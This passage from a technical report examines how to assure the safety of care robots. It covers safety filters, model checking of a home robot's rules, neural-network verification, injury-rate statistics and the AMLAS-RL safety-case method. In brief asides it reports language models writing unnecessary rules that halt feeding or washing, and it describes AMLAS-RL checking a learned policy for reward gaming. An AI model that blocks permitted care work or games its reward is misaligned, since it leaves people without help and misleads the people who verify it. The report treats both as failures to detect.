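| 10 cm | 0 | No approach | No approach |
| 8 cm | −2 cm | Retreat at 20 cm/s or more | Retreat at 2 cm/s or more |

*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) introduced the version of the filter that E²-CARE uses, with α set to 10 in all experiments. A designer can lower the permitted approach speed for particular situations. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cut it to a quarter in one demonstration while the robot held a cup of water.

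Many rules apply at once, so the filter looks for the command *u* that keeps them all while staying as close as possible to the skill's own command:

$$\min_{u,\,s\ge0}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{skill}}\rVert^2+\sum_i s_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_j^{\text{hard}}\ge-\alpha h_j^{\text{hard}},\quad \dot h_i^{\text{soft}}\ge-\alpha h_i^{\text{soft}}-s_i$$

Here *sᵢ* is the amount by which the filter relaxes soft rule *i*, and any relaxation is penalized. The filter cannot relax hard rules. Solving the problem takes about 0.15 milliseconds.

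In E²-CARE's equations, *ḣ* includes only the change caused by the robot's own movement. If a person moves steadily towards the arm at speed *v*, and the arm retreats only as fast as the rule requires, the gap shrinks towards

$$d=10\ \text{cm}-\frac{v}{\alpha}$$

With α at 10 per second, someone leaning in at 50 cm per second could end up about 5 cm from the arm, and someone moving faster than 1 metre per second could hit it. SARA shield avoids this by planning for the furthest the person could move. A developer could also add the person's measured speed to the equation. If the person leaning in at 50 cm per second were 14 cm away, the arm would then have to retreat at 10 cm per second, whereas the present rule would let it approach at 40 cm per second.

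### Results in 130 simulated homes

Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and patient hoists. The tasks were feeding, preparing a meal, bathing and grooming. An attempt counted as a success if the robot finished the task without a collision. A Kinova Gen3 arm succeeded in about 95% of attempts in the comparison of homes and about 87% in a separate comparison of robots.

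The table shows how often this arm was breaking at least one rule, as a percentage of time steps.

| Situation | E²-CARE | With perfect perception | Skills without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 3.9% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Feeding, others at the table | 10.0% | 4.8% | 64.2% |
| Cooking near the person | 8.0% | 0% | 54.2% |
| Cooking with a carer present | 17.2% | 10.9% | 69.3% |
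| Bathing on a bath chair | 24.8% | 16.9% | 66.4% |
| Bathing in bed | 34.1% | 26.5% | 58.4% |
| Combing, person watching television | 13.0% | 3.4% | 61.6% |
| Combing, person talking to a carer | 14.7% | 4.3% | 66.7% |

Across the eight situations, the robot broke a rule an average of 16% of the time with E²-CARE and 63% of the time when no rules were applied. These figures count violations of both hard and soft rules, so a violation could mean that the arm was too close to someone's face or only that it was in front of the television.

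Perfect perception would have reduced the average violation rate from 16% to 8%. The remaining half must have had other causes, such as missing rules, soft rules that were overridden, or an arm that could not reach a better position.

Wu and colleagues say the rules held between 82.8% and 96.1% of the time. That range leaves out both bathing situations, where the robot has to work closest to the body and the rules held only 75.2% and 65.9% of the time.

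The team also tested four other arms. Two of them, a WidowX 250 and a six-jointed Kinova, have a more limited range of movement. They completed their tasks about 75% of the time but followed all the safety rules in only about 55% of time steps. A buyer therefore could not assume that rules tested on one arm would work as well on another.

### User studies with young adults

The team then tested feeding and meal preparation with real people. Each scenario had five participants, three women and two men, aged 20 to 26, so no older people took part. Two robots fed participants at a shared table, and one prepared food beside them with a knife.

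Participants rated how safe the robot seemed, how appropriately it behaved and how satisfied they were. In the feeding study, E²-CARE scored significantly higher on all three than the same skills without rules. Ratings were also high in the cooking study, but it had no comparison because the team considered it unsafe for the robot to use a knife without the rules. When someone came close, the robot moved away and turned the blade aside.

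The studies measured opinions but did not measure success or violation rates. One participant felt safe partly because the robot "seemed aware of my movement". Such opinions help in judging whether people would accept the robot, but a person can feel safe while the robot is breaking a rule they do not know about.

### Filters over learned policies, and what the cameras miss

Stronger evidence that such filters work over learned policies comes from studies of robots avoiding objects. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) put a filter over π0.5 and raised the share of simulated attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. In a harder test with moving objects, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%, while the rate of completed tasks barely changed. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts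 with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

These are large improvements, but 3 contacts in 16 would be unacceptable if the object were a person's face. Agarwal notes that the mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary hazard and exact measurements, neither of which the robot had. When the object moved 30 cm away, the collision rate was 30% if the filter kept using the object's original position, 22% if a camera tracked the object and 18% if the filter had the object's exact shape and motion. In 6 of 624 attempts, the system protected the wrong object.

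The robot's model of its own body can also be incomplete. Agarwal tested Morton and Pavone's filter on the same moving objects and found collisions in 49% of attempts. In that setup, the spheres representing the robot did not reach its open fingertips, so the filter did not protect part of the gripper.

Errors in interpreting the scene can matter more than errors in control. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combined a vision-language model with control barrier functions on a four-legged robot. The robot behaved correctly in about 87% of 30 real trials. The failures came from choosing the wrong rule or misplacing its boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

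Some dangers are hard to express as a distance. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm pulls the pitcher off the table without ever coming near it. Similarly, a care robot straightening a blanket could pull out a catheter tube underneath while keeping the required distance from everything on its map.

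The scene graph can also go out of date. E²-CARE builds it and writes the rules only once per skill, because the first step takes about 1 second and the second takes another 2. A faster program checks for people throughout the movement, taking about 4 milliseconds each time. This addresses a weakness that *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies in other filters, which locate obstacles only at the start and cannot track them. But if a carer put a hot pan beside the arm halfway through a skill, E²-CARE might not write a rule about it until the next skill.

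Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers the controller, and that the safety of the whole system depends on accurate perception.

### Lifting the distance rule for contact

A robot that always stays 10 cm away from people cannot put a spoon in someone's mouth. For this step, E²-CARE switches to a compliant controller that regulates contact using force measurements, and an emergency stop triggers if the force passes a set limit. This is reasonable, but the distance rule no longer protects the person when the robot touches them.

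The exception should therefore be narrow. A developer could lift the rule only for the spoon and the mouth, keep it for the rest of the robot's arm and for the person's eyes, and restore it as soon as the spoon leaves the mouth. Dressing is harder because contact lasts for most of the task and moves along the person's arm. Safety would then depend mainly on the force and joint limits described earlier.

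### Missing and unnecessary rules

To test the rule-writing separately, Wu and colleagues gave the system a perfect map and compared its rules with those of three human annotators. The system found 89% to 95% of the necessary rules, depending on the task, and 86% to 91% of the rules it wrote were valid. These are good results, but the chance of missing at least one rule grows with the number a task needs. If a task needs six rules and the system has an independent 10% chance of missing each, it will miss at least one 47% of the time.

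Writing every rule in advance can be worse. In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues' robot avoided violations in 93% of unsafe tasks when the model wrote the rules from what the camera showed, but in only 17% when a language model wrote them beforehand.

Asking more specific questions reduces omissions. Brunke and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced 78% of the correct rules when they asked for all of them at once and 99% when they asked about one possible danger at a time. Even then, only 60% of its rules were correct. Unnecessary rules can interrupt a task. When Wu and colleagues tested this earlier system, it often stopped at barriers that should not have existed, which in care could leave someone waiting for food or half washed.

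Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can omit rules or be too cautious. Their main protection is to have engineers write the hard rules instead of the model. This works for dangers common to everyone, but a frail person may need a rule that no one could infer from a camera image, such as not lifting the left arm above the shoulder. A carer would have to enter that rule, and the system should then treat it as a hard rule.

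E²-CARE's rules also apply throughout a skill, so they cannot express an order of events, such as waiting until the person has swallowed before offering the next spoonful. The team suggests adding rules about time and order in future work.

### When hard rules conflict

Suppose the arm is between a person in a wheelchair and a carer, and both lean in until they are 8 cm from it. With α at 10 per second, the filter requires the arm to retreat from each of them at 20 cm per second. If they are on exactly opposite sides and the arm cannot move up or sideways fast enough to escape, no command satisfies both rules. The filter's limit on how far it may change the skill's command can cause the same problem by ruling out a fast enough retreat.

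Morton and Pavone warn that a large number of rules "will sometimes be in conflict". They suggest allowing any rule to be broken at a high penalty, which usually produces a reasonable movement but no longer guarantees safety. E²-CARE never relaxes its hard rules. This preserves the guarantee as long as some command satisfies them all, but when none does, the filter has no command to give and the robot needs a separate fallback. In that situation, Agarwal's system carries out the policy's unfiltered command, which would be dangerous near a person.

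A robot that stops suddenly as a fallback can cause a spill, as with the mug of tea in the previous section. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water much less. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second could travel another 22 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds. The developer would need to decide in advance whether avoiding a collision or a spill comes first when there is no time for the gentler stop.

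## Checking behaviour before use: from written rules to learned policies

Safety filters check a robot's movements while it works, but a developer also needs evidence about its behaviour before anyone uses it. If the robot follows written rules, a program can check them against every situation in a model of the home. For learned policies, mathematical proofs so far cover only small networks or narrow ranges of input, so most of the evidence about them has to come from trials. Showing that injuries are rare takes a very large number of trials.

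### The rules of a robot in Hertfordshire

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016), Webster, Dixon and colleagues checked the rules of Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with one arm and a tray. The robot worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors, including on the fridge door and the sofa. Engineers wrote the rules by hand, so the study did not involve reinforcement learning.

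The robot had 31 default rules, each with a condition and a list of actions. If the tray is raised and empty, for example, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray and turns the light white. Other rules cover the doorbell and medicine reminders.

The researchers used model checking, in which a program checks every possible course of events in a simplified model for any that breaks a requirement. They translated the rules into Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together. Existing software then converted the result into input for SPIN, a model checker that engineers have also used on flood barriers and space missions.

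The model also includes a resident. In the first version, the day lasts from noon to 9 p.m., and every hour the resident does one of six things, such as watching television, sending the robot to the kitchen or doing nothing. Six options in each of nine hours give about 10 million possible days. A state is one combination of the time, the robot's location and the model's other variables. Many days pass through the same states, so SPIN had to examine only about 300,000 states.

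One requirement was that if the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is roughly

$$\Box\left[B_{\text{robot}}\left(\text{told to go to kitchen}\right)\Rightarrow\Diamond\,B_{\text{robot}}\left(\text{location}=\text{kitchen}\right)\right]$$

The symbol □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and *B* marks information that the robot has stored as true. The formula includes no deadline, so a robot that arrived three hours late would still satisfy it.

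The other requirements were that the robot go to the sofa when told to, offer to watch television with someone who has been sitting there for an hour with it on, and register at 5 p.m. that medicine is due.

Webster and colleagues then modelled the resident more realistically. They recorded someone living in the house for about four and a half days and built three more models from the recording. The table shows what SPIN needed to check the kitchen requirement in each model.

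| Resident's behaviour | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six options an hour | 302,160 | 10 s |
| Exact replay of 21 recorded hours | 114,501 | 8 s |
| Free choice of 26 activities | 1,122,836 | 107 s |
| Free choice of 133 combinations of activities | 4,470,619 | 872 s |

SPIN found no violation of any of the four requirements in any of the models. This is stronger evidence than a successful trial, because a trial follows only one course of events.

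### What the model left out

The proof covers the robot's decisions but not its movements. The model assumes the robot gets to the kitchen whenever it sets off for it, so it leaves out a blocked doorway or a person standing in the way. It also assumes every sensor is accurate and only one person lives in the house. When the robot offers to watch television, the simulated resident always accepts.

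The formula for the medicine requirement specifies only that the robot will register that medicine is due. Webster and colleagues describe the result as showing that the robot will always remind the person at 5 p.m., but the formula does not cover whether the robot gives the reminder, whether the person hears it or whether they swallow the tablet.

A different model of the same robot produced different results. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. Their model included each rule's priority and whether a more urgent rule could interrupt it. It also let sensor readings change at any moment, so the doorbell could ring while the fridge was open.

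The kitchen requirement was false in this model. Going to the kitchen has a priority of 40 and warning that the fridge door is open has a priority of 60, so the warning can delay or interrupt the trip. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the properties that the group had proved in its preliminary model. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, by Webster, Dixon and colleagues, describes that earlier model, which left out priorities, interruptions and the doorbell ringing.

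A false result can be harmless, since most people would want the robot to answer the door before running an errand, but it can also reveal an unintended conflict. Medicine reminders have a priority of 50 and can be interrupted, so the doorbell or an open fridge could cut one short. Dixon and colleagues did not check whether the robot would give the reminder later. A developer could add that requirement and, if it failed, change the rule's priority before the robot entered anyone's home.

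### Why a learned policy is harder to check

The same method does not work directly on a policy such as the one in the dressing robot built by Hao and colleagues, because that policy is a neural network and has no written rules to translate. Care-O-bot's rules can be translated line by line because each one names its condition and its actions.

The number of possible inputs is also far too large to go through one by one. Suppose that the camera supplies 1,000 points, each located to the nearest centimetre within a cube one metre wide. Each point can then be in a million places, so there are

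$$(10^6)^{1000}=10^{6000}$$

possible inputs, compared with 4.6 million states in the largest Robot House check. Most of these inputs would never occur, but no formula separates the realistic ones from the rest.

Some researchers simplify the problem by dividing the robot's surroundings into a limited number of cells, so that a model checker can explore them. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) warns that in most cases it is unrealistic to assume that such a model is accurate. Cloth is particularly hard to model this way because it can fold in countless ways, and a small fold can determine whether it snags.

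A proof also needs an exact requirement. For Care-O-bot, "the tray is raised" is a single entry in a database, but there is no agreed formula for "the sleeve is caught". A developer could use a substitute, such as a force above 8 newtons while the gripper moves less than 1 cm in three seconds. The proof would then cover only the substitute, so a sleeve slowly twisting someone's wrist at 6 newtons would not count as caught.

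Even a perfect definition might not help if it used only the camera image, because the sleeve can hide the bent elbow that makes it snag. Force measurements help only once the cloth has begun to pull.

Model checking can still be useful for the conventional code around a learned policy, such as the dressing robot's stopping rules. For example, a developer could check that no other instruction ever overrides a request to stop. Dixon and colleagues recommend verifying decisions at this level instead of low-level movement.

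### What tools can prove about neural networks

Neural-network verification tries to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range. Most leading tools calculate bounds on each layer's output and use them to calculate the bounds for the next layer.

A very small example shows both the method and its main difficulty. Suppose that a network receives a distance *d* between 0 and 3 and calculates a speed

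$$v=\max(0,d)-\max(0,d-1)$$

The developer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so simple bounds put the speed anywhere from −2 to 3. These bounds are too loose because they are calculated as if the two terms varied independently, when both depend on the same distance. If the tool splits the range at *d* = 1, the speed equals *d* in the lower part and exactly 1 in the upper part, which proves the requirement.

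Each max(0, ·) operation can require a split like this, and each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such operations could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid most splits by using tighter bounds.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the network met the requirement in 1,982 of them and found an input that broke it in the other 1,182. The table shows how the kind of guarantee changes with the size of the network.

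| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Range of inputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 | Ranges of flight states |
| Safety of simulated control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set bounds |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 5 | 13,000 | Ranges of flight situations |
| Recognising indoor objects | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm |
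| Classifying photographs | 150,000 | 138 million | Small changes to chosen photographs |

The tools can cover every state that matters for the small controllers, but for the large image networks they check only slight variations of particular images. The indoor example is the closest to a home robot, but driving across a carpet moves a robot's camera by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre. None of the competition's networks controlled a robot that handles cloth or touches people.

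A similar check on the dressing policy might prove that its movement barely changes if every camera point shifts by a millimetre. That would be evidence that small sensor errors have little effect, but it would not show that the original movement was safe.

The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The second-placed tool had none, although its developers had written it in two months, largely with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which a developer of care robots would also want.

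### Proofs for robots that act on camera images

Limits on a single output are not enough for a robot, because each movement changes what its camera will see next. A proof has to follow this loop through many steps, which requires a model of what the camera will see. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the verification of such systems as "largely open".

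One study examined emergency braking controlled by a neural network that receives camera images. It replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image for each state of the vehicle. Some of the second network's inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a range of conditions.

The method divides the possible starting states into cells. It first runs simulations from many points in each cell and marks the cell unsafe if any run ends badly. For the remaining cells, it tries to prove that no run can end badly. On a version of the problem with greyscale images, the method classified every cell as safe or unsafe, while the best earlier method left 38% of the state space undecided. With colour images and the new image generator, it classified over 80%.

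The figure for settled cells includes cells where the method found a failure, so a settled cell is not necessarily safe. The guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the generated images match what the real camera would show.

Dressing has many more dimensions. Seven joint angles for the person's arm and six numbers for the gripper's position and orientation make 13, without counting the cloth. Dividing each into only ten intervals gives 10¹³ cells. At a thousandth of a second per cell, checking them all would take more than 300 years on one computer. The check would also need an accurate model of how a sleeve looks and moves around a living arm.

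For now, a developer can prove properties of a safety filter or of the code around a dressing policy, but cannot prove that the policy itself will never hurt anyone, so the evidence about the policy has to be statistical.

### What 168 dressings without an injury would show

Hao and colleagues tested their new policy in 168 dressing attempts, 14 with each of 12 volunteers. Suppose that none of these attempts caused an injury. As with the New Hampshire pilot, the 95% upper bound is the risk at which the chance of such a clean record falls to 5%. If each of *n* attempts carries the same independent risk, this bound is

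$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 168 attempts, the bound is 1.8%. A robot that injured someone in one of every 60 dressings would have about a 6% chance of completing all 168 attempts without an injury.

But the attempts are probably not independent, because each volunteer had the same shoulder in all 14. If injury depends entirely on the person, repeating the test on someone with a healthy shoulder adds no information, and the study has only 12 independent results. The bound is then 22% per person, so the results would be compatible with a robot that injures about one in five people.

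The truth is likely to lie somewhere in between. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{168}{1+(14-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts with the same person.

| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent independent attempts | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 73 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

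Even a modest correlation between attempts on the same person more than doubles the upper bound on the risk of injury. A developer limited to 168 attempts therefore learns more about this risk from dressing 168 people once each than from dressing 12 people 14 times each. Repeated attempts on the same person are still needed to find problems that build up, such as a tired arm or sore skin.

All these bounds apply only to people like the young volunteers, and no formula can turn the volunteers' results into a bound for 85-year-olds with osteoporosis.

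Most robot studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). If nobody were hurt in 20 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of injury per trial would be 14%, falling to 7% with 40 trials.

### Why rare injuries need 300,000 dressings

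A 1.8% risk of injury per dressing would be far too high, since a person dressed twice a day would be injured about 13 times a year. A developer might want to show that fewer than one dressing in 100,000 causes an injury. Each person would then be injured less than once in about 137 years on average, but there could still be up to 73 injuries a year among 10,000 users.

By the same formula, showing this takes about 300,000 injury-free dressings. One robot dressing one person twice a day would need 410 years.

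If one injury occurred, the developer would have to extend the test to about 474,000 dressings to show the same limit, which would take one robot about 650 years.

A robot that only just meets the target, with a true risk of one in 100,000, would also probably fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 dressings without an injury. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true risk of about one in 2.8 million. The developer therefore needs either a much safer robot than the target requires or a way to get more information from each trial.

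### Combining real and simulated trials

Many simulated trials can be run quickly. If one simulated dressing takes a minute of computing, 1,000 processors can run 300,000 of them in about five hours. But a simulator can make the same error every time, so even many trials may give a precise but false answer.

Badithela and colleagues correct for this with a method called SureSim. They run a small number of trials both on the real robot and in simulation, with matching objects and starting positions, and measure the average difference. They then apply that difference to a much larger set of simulated trials. In its simpler form, the estimate is

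$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

where *Y* is a real result, *f* a simulated one, *n* the number of paired trials and *N* the number of additional simulated trials. Suppose that the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials but in 90 of the matching simulations. If it also succeeds in 88% of 2,000 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 78%.

The method also calculates a margin of error that remains valid for small samples. In experiments on handling objects, it needed 20–25% fewer real trials to get an equally precise result. The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results, and Badithela and colleagues include a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

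This works for average performance but offers little help with rare injuries. If 168 paired dressings produce no injury in reality or in simulation, the simulator could still be missing injuries that would happen in up to 1.8% of real dressings. A million more simulated dressings would not lower that figure. Only more real trials, or independent evidence that the simulator reproduces injuries correctly, could lower it.

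SureSim also assumes that the real trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the robot. Trials in which healthy volunteers copy arm movements from a video do not meet this assumption for a robot that will be used in a care home.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Ordinary trials mostly test easy cases. A developer can instead search a simulator for the arm positions, garments and movements most likely to cause harm. Researchers call this falsification because it tries to disprove the claim that the robot is safe.

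A simple search is sometimes enough. Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failures in their braking system by trying random starting states and conditions. They also cite work in which failures found in a learned model of the world also occurred in the real system. Each failure found this way gives the developer something specific to fix without anyone getting hurt.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because it may have missed the dangerous cases. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that the conclusions depend strongly on how well the simulated conditions represent and cover real ones. If the simulated cloth slides more easily than a real sleeve, even a thorough search will miss snags.

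A focused search can also reduce the number of trials needed for a statistical bound. Suppose that a sudden spasm happens in one dressing in 1,000 and that the robot injures people only during spasms. To show that fewer than one dressing in 100,000 causes an injury, the developer has to show that fewer than one spasm in 100 leads to an injury. That takes about 300 trials with a spasm and no injury, instead of 300,000 ordinary trials with no injury, and the robot could perform them in simulation or on a moving mannequin.

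The smaller number of trials is enough only if the assumptions hold. If spasms happen in one dressing in 100, rather than one in 1,000, the same 300 trials show only that fewer than one dressing in 10,000 causes an injury. The mannequin's spasms also have to resemble real ones, and the 999 dressings in every 1,000 without a spasm have to be safe for some other reason. This approach is called importance sampling when dangerous cases are chosen more often and then given less weight. It has helped developers assess self-driving cars. Badithela and colleagues point out that it can give biased results, because the real mix of conditions is hard to reproduce in a simulator.

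### Testing a safeguard separately

A developer can also divide the risk into parts that are easier to measure. Suppose an injury requires both a pull above 18 newtons and a failure of the force stop. If fewer than one dressing in 100 involves such a pull and the stop fails less than once in 1,000 times, the combined risk is below one in 100,000. The developer could show this with about 300 dressings without such a pull and 3,000 successful bench tests of the stop, which need no person present. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

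The multiplication is valid only if hard pulls and failures of the force stop are independent. In the dressing robot, the policy and the stop both rely on forces estimated from the torques in the arm's joints. If that estimate is too low, the policy may pull too hard at the same moment that the stop fails to react. A separate force sensor for the stop would make the two more likely to be independent. The calculation also leaves out injuries that can happen without a hard pull, such as those from a gentle twist of a stiff shoulder.

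### Releasing the robot in stages

Robots are unlikely to dress frail people 300,000 times in any trial before sale, so some of the evidence has to come from use. If 1,000 robots each dressed one person twice a day, they would reach that number in 150 days. This period would be an experiment on the first users, so a developer should keep its early stages small.

A robot that completes 3,000 dressings without an injury could still injure someone in as many as one in 1,000 dressings. At that rate, it could cause about three injuries in a next stage of 3,000 dressings, or about 30 in a stage of 30,000. The possible number of injuries depends on the size of the next stage relative to the total so far, so a developer who doubles the total each time risks far fewer injuries per stage than one who multiplies it by ten. A rule that pauses every robot after the first serious injury limits the harm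 further.

That rule works only if someone notices the injury and reports it quickly. During a week's delay, 1,000 robots would dress people 14,000 more times. A person with dementia may be unable to say how a bruise appeared, so someone would have to check users' skin and joints regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

Adding up results from the stages also assumes that the policy and the users stay much the same. Early users may be stronger than later ones, because developers and care homes will start with the people least likely to be hurt.

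Early stages will probably have a carer in the room too. If the carer frees a caught sleeve before it hurts anyone, the dressing session counts as injury-free, although the same snag could injure someone alone at home. The developer should therefore record every intervention and count those that prevented harm as failures when deciding whether the robot can work without a carer.

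## Arguing that a learned component is safe: AMLAS-RL

By the time a dressing robot is ready for sale, its developer may have test results for the policy, bench tests of the force stop and a proof about the safety filter. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe to use, so engineers use a safety case to explain how they fit together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for dressing volunteers in a laboratory would therefore not cover using the same robot in a bedroom.

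The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. For example, the claim that a robot will not strain someone's shoulder might depend on the claims that the robot never pulls harder than 10 newtons and that 10 newtons cannot strain that shoulder. Force readings could support the first, but the second requires measurements of frail people, which are still missing. A written argument makes this gap easier to see than a folder of test results does.

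### How AMLAS works

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS for components that use machine learning. It provides argument patterns, diagrams that link claims to their evidence and assumptions. The developer fills in these patterns during six stages of work, from deciding what the component must do to installing it in the finished machine. After a failure at one stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

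AMLAS begins with safety requirements that engineers have already set for the whole machine, and it assumes they are correct. The evidence for them belongs in a separate safety case for the machine. For a care robot, the requirements would include the force limit. If that limit is too high, a developer could complete all six stages properly and still produce a robot that pulls too hard.

The method was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that has to recognise pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The developers turn this into a measurable requirement, for example that each box the model draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They can check every box against a labelled picture. A robot trained by reinforcement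 learning has no labelled answers to check against, because many different movements can be right or wrong depending on what follows.

### What changes for reinforcement learning

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the method for this kind of robot.

| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Unchanged |
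| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable terms, such as error rates | Set requirements for whole sequences of actions |
| 3. Data | Prepare datasets for training, internal testing and verification | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| 4. Learning | Train and test the model | Also record the reward and any separate cost for harm |
| 5. Verification | Check the finished model against its requirements | Also look for reward gaming and test dangerous situations |
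| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the whole machine and log its errors | Also log the sequence of actions that led to each error |

In the second stage, the developer also marks any requirement that conflicts with the robot's task, as gentle pulling can conflict with fast dressing.

The biggest change is in the third stage. A supervised model learns from a fixed set of examples, which an inspector can examine before training. In reinforcement learning, the robot's actions determine what data it gathers. If it never pulls a sleeve past a sharply bent elbow, it has no data about that movement. An inspector therefore has to examine the process that will generate the data.

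The training plan describes this process, including the simulator, how each attempt starts and ends, and what the developers will record. The internal test plan sets out how they will judge the result. A separate team writes the verification plan. The developers cannot see it while they are building the system, so they cannot tune the robot to pass the final tests.

AMLAS has four criteria for judging a dataset, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the conditions of use (completeness) and supply the same kind of sensor data as the real robot (relevance). The training plan has to make the robot explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice (balance).

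### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL with a small wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It exists only in simulation, and there are no people in the scene. The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. All of these are in random positions. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one at each time step. The three safety requirements are:

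1. It reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
3. It hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The developers planned to train it for 500 attempts, each lasting up to 500 steps. This was twice as long as the energy would last, to give the vehicle more chance to explore. The reward at each step was

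$$R_t=\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)-c_t$$

where *D* is the distance to the goal, β is a constant, and the penalty *c* is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The paper prints the penalties with a minus sign, which would make a collision add 10 points, but the vehicle's low collision rate suggests that this is only a misprint.

The vehicle passed the developers' own tests, and the verification team then checked it in three ways.

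| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Required* | *At least 60%* | *At most 20* | *At most 10%* |
| Developers' test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

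When the vehicle started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle, it failed the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage to reconsider all three plans. They do not report retraining the vehicle, and they describe the deployment stage only as something the team would do later.

The targeted test revealed a weakness that the developers' 1,000 random trials had missed, which is good evidence for having a separate verification team. The passes are less convincing, because the margin of error on the success rate is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 trials, and a vehicle with a true rate slightly below 60% could easily have scored 60.2%. With 250 trials the margin is about 6 points, so the failure on the first requirement could also be due to chance.

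The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the test results are only averages. The average would be about 15.6 steps if four missions in five spent 5 steps in the zones and the fifth spent 58. But an average above 20 proves that some missions exceeded the limit.

For the model checking, the team described the vehicle at each moment by its status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, then used the 5,000 trials to estimate how often one such state led to another. The earlier check of Care-O-bot used the robot's written rules instead of estimates. If few trials start near the obstacle, the overall result will barely reflect those that do.

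The model-checking formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results make the intended meaning clear, but a similar mistake in a real safety case could lead a team to prove the wrong property.

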